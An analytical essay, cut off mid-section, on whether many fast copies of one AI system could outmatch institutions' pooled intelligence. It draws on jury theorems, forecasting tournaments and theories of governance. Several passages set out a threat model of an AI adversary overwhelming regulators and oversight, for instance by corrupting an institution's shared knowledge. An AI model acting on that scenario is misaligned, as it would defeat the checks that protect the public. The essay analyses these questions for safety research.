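# Collective Institutional Intelligence versus a Single Highly Capable Adversary

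## The argument and the terms it uses

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, and it can be higher or lower than that of the group's best member. Large societies depend for it on institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and roles through which many people decide or act, such as agencies, courts, firms and markets. A tax authority employs accountants, lawyers, programmers and investigators, and it keeps its files after they leave. A fraudster who is cleverer than any one of these officials still has to evade all of them, usually with only a few accomplices.

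Researchers in economics, political theory and AI safety now ask whether the same advantage would hold against an AI system. The owner of a trained model can run many instances, or copies, of it at once, at speeds faster than human thought. These copies count as a single adversary because they share an aim, but their number makes them more like an organisation. The fair comparison is therefore with an institution's aggregate capacity, meaning what all its members together can work out and do in a given time, minus what is lost in coordinating them.

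### The five steps

The argument that institutions would lose their advantage runs as follows.

1. Institutions combine many minds into a capacity that no individual matches.
2. This capacity helps them detect and restrain able individuals.
3. A developer can copy an AI system, speed it up and give every copy the same aim.
4. One AI system could therefore match an institution's aggregate capacity.
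5. The advantage in step 1 would then vanish.

Steps 1 and 2 describe people and are supported by a long record, while much of the rest is extrapolation. The evidence for step 1 comes from work on averaging and voting, which explains when a group's pooled answer beats its members' own answers, and from work on how firms and markets use knowledge that no one person holds. The advantage of groups is not guaranteed, because groups whose members tend to make the same mistakes gain little from adding more people, and some tasks cannot be divided. However, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models firms in which people with complementary skills can outperform AI that is more capable than the average human, so step 1 might hold for a while even against strong AI.

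H. L. A. Hart gives a classic statement of step 2 in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he counts "approximate equality" among the plain facts on which law rests. He writes that people differ in strength and even more in intellect, but nobody is so far ahead as to dominate the rest for long without help, and even the strongest must sleep. Those who willingly support the rules are therefore normally stronger than any likely combination of lawbreakers. Hart adds that if some people were immensely stronger than others and better able to do without rest, organised sanctions could fail, and the weak would have to submit on the best terms they could get. His real-life example is relations between very unequal states. An AI of the kind in step 3 comes uncomfortably close to this exception.

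Copying and speed are ordinary properties of software. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that operators can duplicate an AI system along with its memory of past work, pause and resume copies, and let copies share what they learn at high bandwidth. How many copies they can run, and how fast, depends on the growth of computing power. The shared aim in step 3 is less certain. An operator can give every copy the same instructions, but only experiments can show whether thousands of copies will follow them throughout a long task.

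Step 4 is more doubtful for present systems. Copies that work together have to communicate and wait for one another, which can cancel out what the extra copies add. An agent team is several copies or models that exchange messages while working on one task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues treat it as an open question when such a team does better than one strong model with tools, though they note that voting among agents helps on simple, self-contained problems. Imas and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still judged current models fairly poor at coordinating.

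*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) more or less assumes step 5, that reactive regulators will always lag behind an agent that plans, negotiates and commits faster than they can follow. This is plausible if the regulators are unaided humans, but they may run the same AI themselves, in which case step 4 no longer compares people with machines. The adversary could also join the discussions through which an institution pools its judgement, and then it could do damage well before it matched the institution's capacity.

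### Speed, numbers and quality

Superintelligence loosely means an AI that outperforms humans on virtually all tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality forms of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of an emulation, a working software replica of a brain. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is a little over 900 years). Events in the outside world would seem very slow to it, so any task that depends on a delivery or a laboratory result would involve a very long wait.

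A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, according to the EA Forum's *collective superintelligence* entry, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. The closest existing equivalent is a large company. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, gives the example of designing every part of a smartphone, a job that can be split into pieces small enough for individual people to work on in parallel. A company still doesn't qualify, because Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than present human groups.

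Quality superintelligence means better thinking. Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), compares it to the gap between humans and other animals, which no amount of extra time would close. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who write or speak about the dangers of AI, give similar replies to people who compare AI to corporations.

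The five-step argument requires only that the AI be fast and have many copies. It could hold even if the AI were no cleverer than a competent official, provided there were enough copies and they ran fast enough. Higher-quality intelligence would make the institution's position worse, and Bostrom thought that any one of the three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually lead to the others.

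Grace adds a reason to think speed is worth more than numbers. A fast system can do in sequence what a group does in parallel, and it avoids the overhead of communication, so it should do at least as well as a comparable group. The obvious objection is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. Grace answers that one fast system could try varied approaches at different times, which is fair in principle but assumes the system has varied approaches to try.

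Institutions are also slow compared with their own members. Grace observes that if someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react as quickly as anybody. But the company may have needed months or years to apply its collective intelligence to the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. Against a very fast adversary, an institution would have to respond to the first moves with whatever it had already prepared.

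### How much capacity is "an institution's"?

Step 4 doesn't specify the size of the group, which could be anything from a village council to the whole of particle physics. Genewein and colleagues do specify a size. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. More concretely, an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artefacts (textbooks, for instance) of 2010. It should also be faster, say by a factor of ten or more. The group of experts is about as large as an entire specialised research field or a big corporation. Genewein and colleagues assume that it achieves the best result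 it could reach under any arrangement, even if that means leaving the job to its most brilliant member.

The comparison limits the human group to 2010 technology so that the standard stays fixed. People become more capable as their tools improve, and in the extreme case a group of humans could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues reason that a group with 2010 technology and ten years to work could not do that.

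This yardstick lets us put numbers into step 4. In ten years, 10,000 experts, the low end of the range, would do 100,000 expert-years of work, which the AI has one year to equal. If each copy matched one expert at human speed, that would take 100,000 copies, and the problem would have to be divisible into ten times as many parallel parts as it was for the experts. At ten times human speed, 10,000 copies would be enough, with the same division of labour as the experts. Both figures assume that the copies lose no more work to coordination than the experts do. The vague claim that an AI "could match" an institution thus becomes a set of claims about how many copies there are, how fast they work and how much work they lose to coordination, each of which could turn out to be false.

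Unlike this ideal group, real regulators coordinate imperfectly and spread their staff over many problems, so an AI could overwhelm one of them while falling well short of ASI. But regulators also have the tools available to them at the time, including AI, which make them harder to overwhelm.

Genewein and colleagues lean towards accepting step 4. They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would not amount to ASI. Elsewhere in the report they are more cautious. They note that human organisations seem to gain from both parallel work and specialisation, but leave open how much a collective of near-identical models could gain from specialising.

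### Two starting positions

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, rejects the idea of a coming contest between people and a superior machine. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk Weyl gave at Harvard, *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For* (2025), describes religions, corporations, markets and democracies as the real superintelligences. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, Weyl said in the talk that they have capabilities humans lack on their own. One example was Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Line workers received selected information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own step.

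Weyl thinks such a system is held together by common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Without it, people who privately agree cannot act together. *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here*, from Columbia's Data Science Institute, reports that at Columbia University two weeks later, Weyl pointed to China's so-called 50 Cent Army, which floods social platforms with distraction and division. Weyl wants engineers to build AI into human institutions, because systems cut off from people lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

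Part of the disagreement is over the word "superintelligence". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and expressly excluded companies and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual can, but in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Institutions do pass Weyl's looser test, but a well-organised team of AI copies might too, and the test doesn't establish which would be more capable. Weyl's remarks on common knowledge matter more for the argument, because an adversary who destroys an institution's common knowledge lowers its aggregate capacity and so needs less capability to match it.

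In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost (2026) argues that theories of government tacitly assume "cognitive comparability", a rough parity of cognitive architecture between governors and governed. His examples concern what people need to hold power to account. John Rawls asked that citizens be able to follow the justifications for political power. Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if they can contest interference in their lives, so they must be able to tell when it is arbitrary.

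Central banks show how oversight can work despite a moderate gap in knowledge. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but they publish minutes, testify before committees and depend on politicians for appointment. Legislators with staff economists can see whether inflation is on target. If the minutes are obscure, testimony and appointments still act as checks. Rost calls this gap bounded. It becomes radical when the overseers can no longer judge performance for themselves. All these checks then weaken together, because each depends on that ability.

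This is a serious argument for the move from step 4 to step 5, but it does not support step 4, because Rost assumes an AI that substantially exceeds every human institution. One objection is that this assumption settles the verdict in advance. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing bodies. For example, central banks largely pass the accountability test, while a sentencing algorithm partly fails the legitimacy test. This reply shows that the tests can distinguish between institutions, but not that any AI will open up a radical gap. Rost's imagined AI also holds public office and at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so an outright adversary would be a harder case.

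Hart and David Hume each stated a version of the assumption openly. In *Hume on Resentment*, Annette Baier discusses Hume's imagined species of rational creatures too weak in body and mind to resist us. Hume thought our dealings with them would not count as society, because society "supposes a degree of equality". Hart and Hume were mostly concerned with the power to resist, though, and Rost with the ability to follow and judge what the other side is doing. Some checks don't require the two sides to have comparable abilities, since a person can cut off a computer's electricity without understanding anything it computes.

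## How averaging and voting make a group more accurate than its members

The simplest way to combine many people's judgments is to ask them all the same question and pool the answers. Juries do this by voting, and panels of economists do it by averaging their forecasts. The pooled answer can be more accurate than most members' own answers, even if nobody in the group is unusually able, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. How much they cancel depends on the group's size, each member's accuracy, and whether members tend to make the same mistakes.

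### Majority voting

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet analyzed voting in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. The modern version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The chance that the majority is right then rises steadily and approaches certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties).

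Suppose each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right. In a group of three, the majority is right if all three are right (16.6%) or exactly two are (40.8%), for a total of 57.5%. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 voters, over 99.9% of the time.

Suppose each voter chooses between two options and independently has a 55% chance of being right. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles close to 55% as the votes accumulate, so the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. The majority is still wrong about one time in six with 101 voters, but almost never with 1,001.

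If each voter is right 55% of the time, adding two voters makes the majority more likely to be right. The new voters can change the result only if the existing majority is a single vote and both oppose it. When the vote is that close, they turn a wrong result into a right one with probability 0.45 × 0.55², or 13.6%, and a right result into a wrong one with probability 0.55 × 0.45², or 11.1%.

Adding voters strengthens whatever tendency they already have, so it makes the majority less accurate when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority vote of 101 people is right about 16% of the time and that of 1,001 people less than 0.1% of the time. The most accurate jury is then a single person.

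The theorem can also be used to estimate roughly how large a group must be to match a very able individual. Someone who is right 90% of the time is more accurate than the group of 101, but about 160 of the 55% voters would match them. Matching a person who is right 99% of the time would take about 540. A ministry could easily find that many people, but these figures assume that they vote independently.

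### Averaging estimates

Many questions call for a number instead of a yes or no. Here the gain from pooling follows from an identity that social scientists often call the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean. Suppose three officials estimate the cost of a project at 80, 100 and 150 million, and it costs 105 million. Their errors are −25, −5 and 45, so their average squared error is 891.7. The mean guess is 110, and the guesses differ from it by −30, −10 and 40, which gives a variance of 866.7. The average squared error minus the variance is 25, the square of the mean guess's error of 5.

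The identity holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is the average guess's error plus the difference between that person's guess and the average. If we square this sum and take the mean over everyone, the cross term disappears because differences from an average always add up to zero. The mean squared error therefore equals the squared error of the average guess plus the variance of the guesses.

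Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error. The average guess can still be less accurate than the best member's. In the example it is as accurate as the guess of the official who said 100, but the group didn't need to know in advance which official to trust.

Diversity helps when people's errors point in different directions without being much larger. A wild guess adds disagreement but can still make the group less accurate, because it raises the average squared error as well as the variance. If a fourth official guesses 290 million, the variance rises to 6,725, but the average squared error rises to 9,225, and the mean guess of 155 million is now off by 50 million.

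### When judges share their mistakes

The assumption that voters err independently is the weak point in Condorcet's theorem. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because the same causes affect them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared conditions such as a hot or noisy room. If one voter is wrong, it is more likely that something misled everyone.

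Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors, and the members of many expert panels, normally share a single body of evidence. That evidence may be misleading, and they have no separate access to the truth. Suppose it misleads in one case out of ten. Each juror is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound and 30% of the time when it misleads, or 66% overall. A very large jury will get nearly all the sound cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy approaches 90%, and only better evidence can raise that limit.

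Separating the cases with sound evidence from those with misleading evidence makes the jurors' errors independent within each group, but the theorem still fails for the misleading cases. Jurors are right less than half the time in those cases, which violates the theorem's other assumption, so a bigger jury does worse. The encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because the facts that must be held fixed to make voters independent include the ones that make them incompetent.

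Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem from weaker assumptions and conclude that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In the example, the large jury reaches 90% accuracy, compared with 66% for a single juror. They add that their version gives education and deliberation a role, whereas both seem unnecessary in Condorcet's model because group size alone guarantees success.

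#### The effective number of judges

For averages, one formula gives the size of the loss. Take n judges whose errors all have the same variance, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The variance of the average error is then the variance of one judge's error multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With fully independent judges the multiplier would be one divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges, meaning how many independent judges would be as informative as the actual group:

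effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Judges (n) | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 2 |

A thousand judges are thus worth about ten independent ones if the correlation r between their errors is 0.1, and about two if it is 0.5. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many judges there are, because each judge's error has a part unique to that judge and a part shared by all. Averaging shrinks the unique part towards zero but does not reduce the shared part.

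The formula strictly applies to averages, but it is a fair guide to votes. In the jury example the correlation is 0.064, so the ceiling is equivalent to about 16 independent jurors, and a majority of 15 independent jurors who are each right 66% of the time would indeed be right about 90% of the time. Correlation lowers accuracy much more for Condorcet's thousand voters, who are each right 55% of the time. If r is 0.1, their majority is right only a little over 60% of the time.

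At these sizes, reducing the correlation helps far more than adding people. With a thousand judges and r at 0.1, adding another thousand raises the effective number from 9.9 to just under 10, while halving the correlation nearly doubles it. An agency whose analysts all trained at the same schools and read the same briefing would gain more by hiring a few outsiders than by doubling its staff.

The derivation also applies to judges that are AI models. Copies of one model have the same training and the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its answers), so their errors are probably quite similar, though how similar has to be measured. If r were 0.5, a million copies would together be about as accurate as two independent ones. Their operator can try to lower r by mixing in other models or giving the copies different evidence, just as the agency can hire outsiders.

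The ceiling is therefore a problem for step 4 of the argument, which relies on the number of copies, but only partly. It applies only when everyone answers the same question, so a thousand copies that each check a different tax return still check a thousand returns. It also limits only the gain from pooling, so more accurate copies still make a more accurate group. If the variance of each copy's error is a fifth of a person's, two effective copies are as accurate as ten fully independent people.

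### Human forecasting tournaments

Forecasting is a good test of this because people state probabilities that can later be checked against events. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group estimated probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anybody in 2013. The organisers tried to pick questions on which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10% and 90%.

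IARPA scored the forecasts with a form of the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Because the score is a squared error, the averaging identity guarantees that a crowd's average forecast scores at least as well as its members do on average. The informative comparisons are therefore with the best individuals and with other ways of pooling forecasts.

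The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament with thousands of online volunteers. It pooled their forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and then moved the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. This adjustment makes sense when forecasters know different things. If several of them each arrive at 70% from separate evidence, someone who had all the evidence would be more confident than 70%. The adjustment would not be justified on these grounds if they had all read the same newspaper. Each year the project also named roughly its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work in teams.

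By Tetlock's account, the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the rival teams. The control group's forecast also combined the forecasts of a crowd, so the project mainly showed that a well-selected and carefully pooled crowd can do much better than an ordinary one.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a longer record of comparing crowds with individuals. Its community prediction is a median of all users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. In every two-year period since 2016, this median has ranked among the top ten on the site's leaderboard, so it beats nearly everyone who contributes to it. A few people do better, some perhaps by luck.

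Crowds also tend to be well calibrated: events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms found this across 12 domains, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. The ceiling would lead us to expect that exception, since averaging does not remove a bias that most of the crowd shares. Calibration is also a modest standard, because a forecaster can meet it perfectly by always giving the long-run frequency of an event, which tells nobody anything specific about the case at hand.

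Selecting skilled forecasters seems to help even against a crowd with money at stake. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the superforecasters' forecasts with prices on Polymarket, a betting market, on the day before the US midterm elections. Over 16 races, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, but a Republican win would have widened the superforecasters' lead.

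Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, sells the superforecasters' work, so it benefits when they look accurate. The 16 Senate races are also a weaker test than 16 independent events would be, because a national swing affects them all. The superforecasters gave the Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won all four, but those four forecasts may reflect a single good judgement about the national mood.

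### AI forecasters against people

ForecastBench is a public benchmark that scores AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. It uses "market" questions from prediction platforms and "dataset" questions that a program generates from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Scores run from 0% to 100%, and an uninformed guess gets 50%, according to the research group Epoch AI. In 2024 superforecasters clearly beat the best language model.

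The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in that direction about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events and so give less advantage to a machine that can look up a lot of data. On dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary rankings.

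Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The two groups therefore answered different questions, and comparing them requires a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. This is a good reason to discount the top system's result, but a weaker one when several developers reach the same level together.

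A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, an earlier update on the benchmark, complained that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. That criticism applies less to the current leader, Cassi's system, which is closer to a small panel than to a single forecaster. It searches for recent information, collects forecasts from an ensemble of models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

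The Metaculus tournaments avoid the problem of the old baseline because people and machines answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their records on the site, competed on 99 questions against ten bots that had qualified on a separate set. Metaculus pooled each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero is a tie, and a score of −20 means that the bots' probability was about 18% lower than the professionals'.

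The bot team averaged −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 and −17.7 in the next two quarters, and −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score as −0.26, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935).

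The best human forecasters still beat the best bots individually, but their lead is shrinking. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. The spring bots seem to have gained more from pooling than the professionals did, since they lost as individuals but nearly tied as a team. This is possibly because the professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which may have improved each person's forecast but left less disagreement among them, so that taking the median helped less.

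Adding bots to a team helped only up to a point. In Metaculus's analysis of the spring season, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores got worse beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots that join as the team grows. Correlated errors would explain why the gains stop so early, but these results can't separate the two effects. One bot maker included the model Grok in an ensemble because its errors had a low correlation with those of the other models. That bot finished 11th in the spring, the best result for any bot with published code.

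AI agents have done even better in the open Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) counted five among the top ten in late August, including the leader, though the summer season hadn't ended. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such agents, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks their main strength is research, since an agent can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the files of Ethiopia's election board. If he is right, much of the agents' success comes from gathering more evidence, which also raises the limit on how accurate pooled forecasts can be.

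Hiring more people would not restore a comfortable human lead. If the professionals' errors have a correlation of 0.1, increasing their number from ten to a hundred raises the effective number of independent forecasters from about five to about nine, and increasing it to a thousand adds less than one more. An institution can also use the AI forecasters, and the best human forecasters already use AI for research.

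Forecasters in all these tournaments predict whether something will happen. But an agency choosing a policy needs to know what will happen under each option, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the abilities that researchers still have to test in AI. Alexander considers it settled that AI is at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions.

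## How agencies and markets combine knowledge that no one person holds

Averaging and voting combine answers to a question that everybody in the group tries to answer. Most of the work in a firm or agency is instead divided among people who know different things. In a customs service, an inspector knows which containers looked odd this morning, a chemist knows what a residue means and a lawyer knows what a court will accept. None of them could do the others' jobs. The service can outperform each of them because together they know more than one person could, provided the knowledge reaches whoever has to act on it. Markets and agencies convey that knowledge in different ways.

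### Prices

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how markets combine scattered knowledge and argued against central planning. He pointed out that much of the knowledge an economy runs on concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. The people nearby know these facts, which soon change. A planning board would have to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location and quality and so lose the details that matter. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions.

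That person knows little about the rest of the economy, however, and prices provide some of the missing information. Hayek's example is tin. Suppose a mine closes. Its customers look for tin elsewhere and bid up the price. A cannery that has never heard of the mine notices only that tin costs more, so it moves some of its products into glass jars. Glassmakers get more orders and buy more of their own materials, whose prices rise in turn. Thousands of firms end up using less tin, or less of its substitutes, and hardly any of them know why. They don't need to know, because the cannery should do the same thing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

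Hayek granted that a single mind with all the relevant information could, in principle, reach the same result, but he argued that no such mind exists because nobody can gather the information in one place. His argument is therefore more about access to facts than about intelligence. A cleverer planner or a very capable AI with the same statistics would still not know about the idle machine. But an AI with copies in many workplaces and access to their records would know far more than any planning board of 1945, so the obstacle is smaller now. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, so his argument largely doesn't apply to a contest over, say, software flaws.

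Prices have a weakness too. Since the cannery doesn't know why tin has become more expensive, it can't distinguish a real shortage from one a trader has faked. Hayek was concerned with how little people need to know to act well, and didn't consider participants who set out to mislead them.

### The share prices of the Challenger contractors

Researchers can time this process in financial markets because exchanges record every trade. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, examined the trades that followed the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. The shuttle's four main contractors were listed companies. Rockwell built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the booster rockets.

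The news reached the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. Five minutes later the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol because too many people wanted to sell. Trading in the other three continued. The table gives the price changes, calculated from Maloney and Mulherin's figures.

| Period | Morton Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:30 to noon | halted | −5.8% | −3.2% | −5.8% |
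| 11:30 to 12:36 | −6.0% | −4.8% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| 11:30 to 1:00 | −7.7% | −4.8% | −6.7% | −4.3% |
| Whole day | −11.9% | −2.1% | −3.3% | −2.5% |

By the close, Morton Thiokol's fall was more than six standard deviations outside its usual daily movement, while the other companies' falls were all within two. Maloney and Mulherin conclude that the market had identified the guilty company within minutes. They base that timing on the trading halt, because the prices took longer to separate. When Morton Thiokol resumed trading on Nasdaq at 12:36, it had lost less than Martin Marietta, and at one o'clock it had lost only a percentage point more. The gap widened during the afternoon, as the other stocks recovered and Morton Thiokol kept falling. Blose, Bornkamp and colleagues (1996), in *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that the market identified Morton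 Thiokol, but put the time at "within days".

The company did depend more on NASA, which accounted for 18% of its sales and 9% to 12% of the others'. Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a fall of about 4.5%, well short of 12%. They also calculate that the disaster later cost the company nearly the same amount as the $200 million its shares lost in value. About three-quarters of that cost is profit they assume the company would have made on a contract it decided not to bid for, which makes the match less impressive.

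In June, after more than four months, a presidential commission blamed the seals in Morton Thiokol's boosters, which had lost their resilience in the cold. The public had a good idea of this by 11 February, when Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, demonstrated the effect at a press conference. The commission also had a much harder task than the traders. It had to find out which part had failed and why, and support its answer with evidence, while the traders only had to judge which of four companies was most likely to suffer, and a random guess had a one in four chance of being right.

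Informed trading is the usual explanation for results like this one, but nobody has found the informed traders in this case. Maloney and Mulherin found no record of Morton Thiokol insiders trading that day, although junior engineers would not have had to report their trades. The possible gains were also small. Everyone who sold the company's shares between the explosion and the halt avoided losses of about $114,000 in total. Somebody who bought the other three companies' shares as they fell and sold them at the close would have made 0.5%, on a day when the Dow Jones index rose 1.1%. Floor traders may have pieced the answer together from early orders and telephone calls, but this is a guess.

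Some people had long known about the problem with the seals. A NASA analyst warned of it in July 1985, and shortly before the launch engineers at Morton Thiokol recommended postponing because of the cold. The share price showed no sign of this knowledge during earlier launches and reflected it only after the explosion, but NASA and its contractor had it in time to save the crew.

### Specialists, files and superiors

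An agency has no market prices to combine what its members know, so it needs rules about who learns what. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon thought attention was the scarce resource in such a system. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he argued that a new unit or computer reduces the demands on the rest of an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out.

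In a tax authority, for example, a clerk or a program checks each return and closes the ordinary ones. A return with an odd feature, such as a loan from a foreign trust, goes to a specialist in trusts. The specialist consults the taxpayer's file, which contains notes by officials who may have left years ago, and writes a short assessment. A superior reads the assessment, compares it with similar cases and decides whether to prosecute. Because the assessment condenses thousands of pages into one, the superior can supervise far more work than anyone could read.

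The drawback is that the superior sees conclusions without most of the evidence. James March and Herbert Simon called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958). The specialist may have been only 60% sure that the loan was genuine, but once the specialist reports it as genuine, everyone higher up tends to treat that as a fact.

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) gave an economic reason for arranging people in layers. An agency could send each case straight to the right expert if it were always clear who that was, but finding out often takes time and effort. It is then more efficient for front-line workers to learn the most common problems and pass anything they can't solve to people who have learned the rarer ones.

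A simple version of the model shows how much this saves. Suppose each official handles one case a day and can solve a share k of them. An expert spends a fraction h of a day on each case that an official passes up. One expert can then support this many officials:

n = 1 / (h × (1 − k))

If officials can solve 90% of cases and an expert needs a tenth of a day for each of the rest, one expert can support 100 officials, and the agency pays for the rare knowledge once instead of a hundred times. If the officials can solve only 80%, the expert can support just 50. If better communication halves the expert's time per case, each expert can support twice as many officials, and the agency can train its front line less and rely on experts more. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) reviewed the research based on this model and found that the evidence supported its main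 implications, though they described the empirical work as still young.

Referring hard cases to experts works only if officials recognise the cases they can't solve. An official who mistakes a hard case for an ordinary one closes it, and the expert never hears of it. Most unusual cases look unusual because nobody has tried to disguise them. Fraudsters do disguise theirs, so the cases that most need an expert may be the least likely to reach one.

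### Whether diverse problem solvers beat the ablest ones

An agency assembling a team for a hard problem can choose the people with the best individual records or people who approach problems differently from one another. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a randomly selected team can beat a team of the best performers. Political theorists have used their result to defend democracy against rule by experts, and the claim has appeared in a brief to the US Supreme Court on university admissions.

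Hong and Page based the claim on a simulation and a theorem. In the simulation, the possible solutions to a problem are 2,000 points in a ring, each with a random height, and higher points are better. A problem solver is a list of three step lengths, for example 12, 4 and 5. It moves 12 points along if that point is higher, then tries 4, then 5, and repeats until none of them helps. Solvers in a team take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck, until none can improve on the current point.

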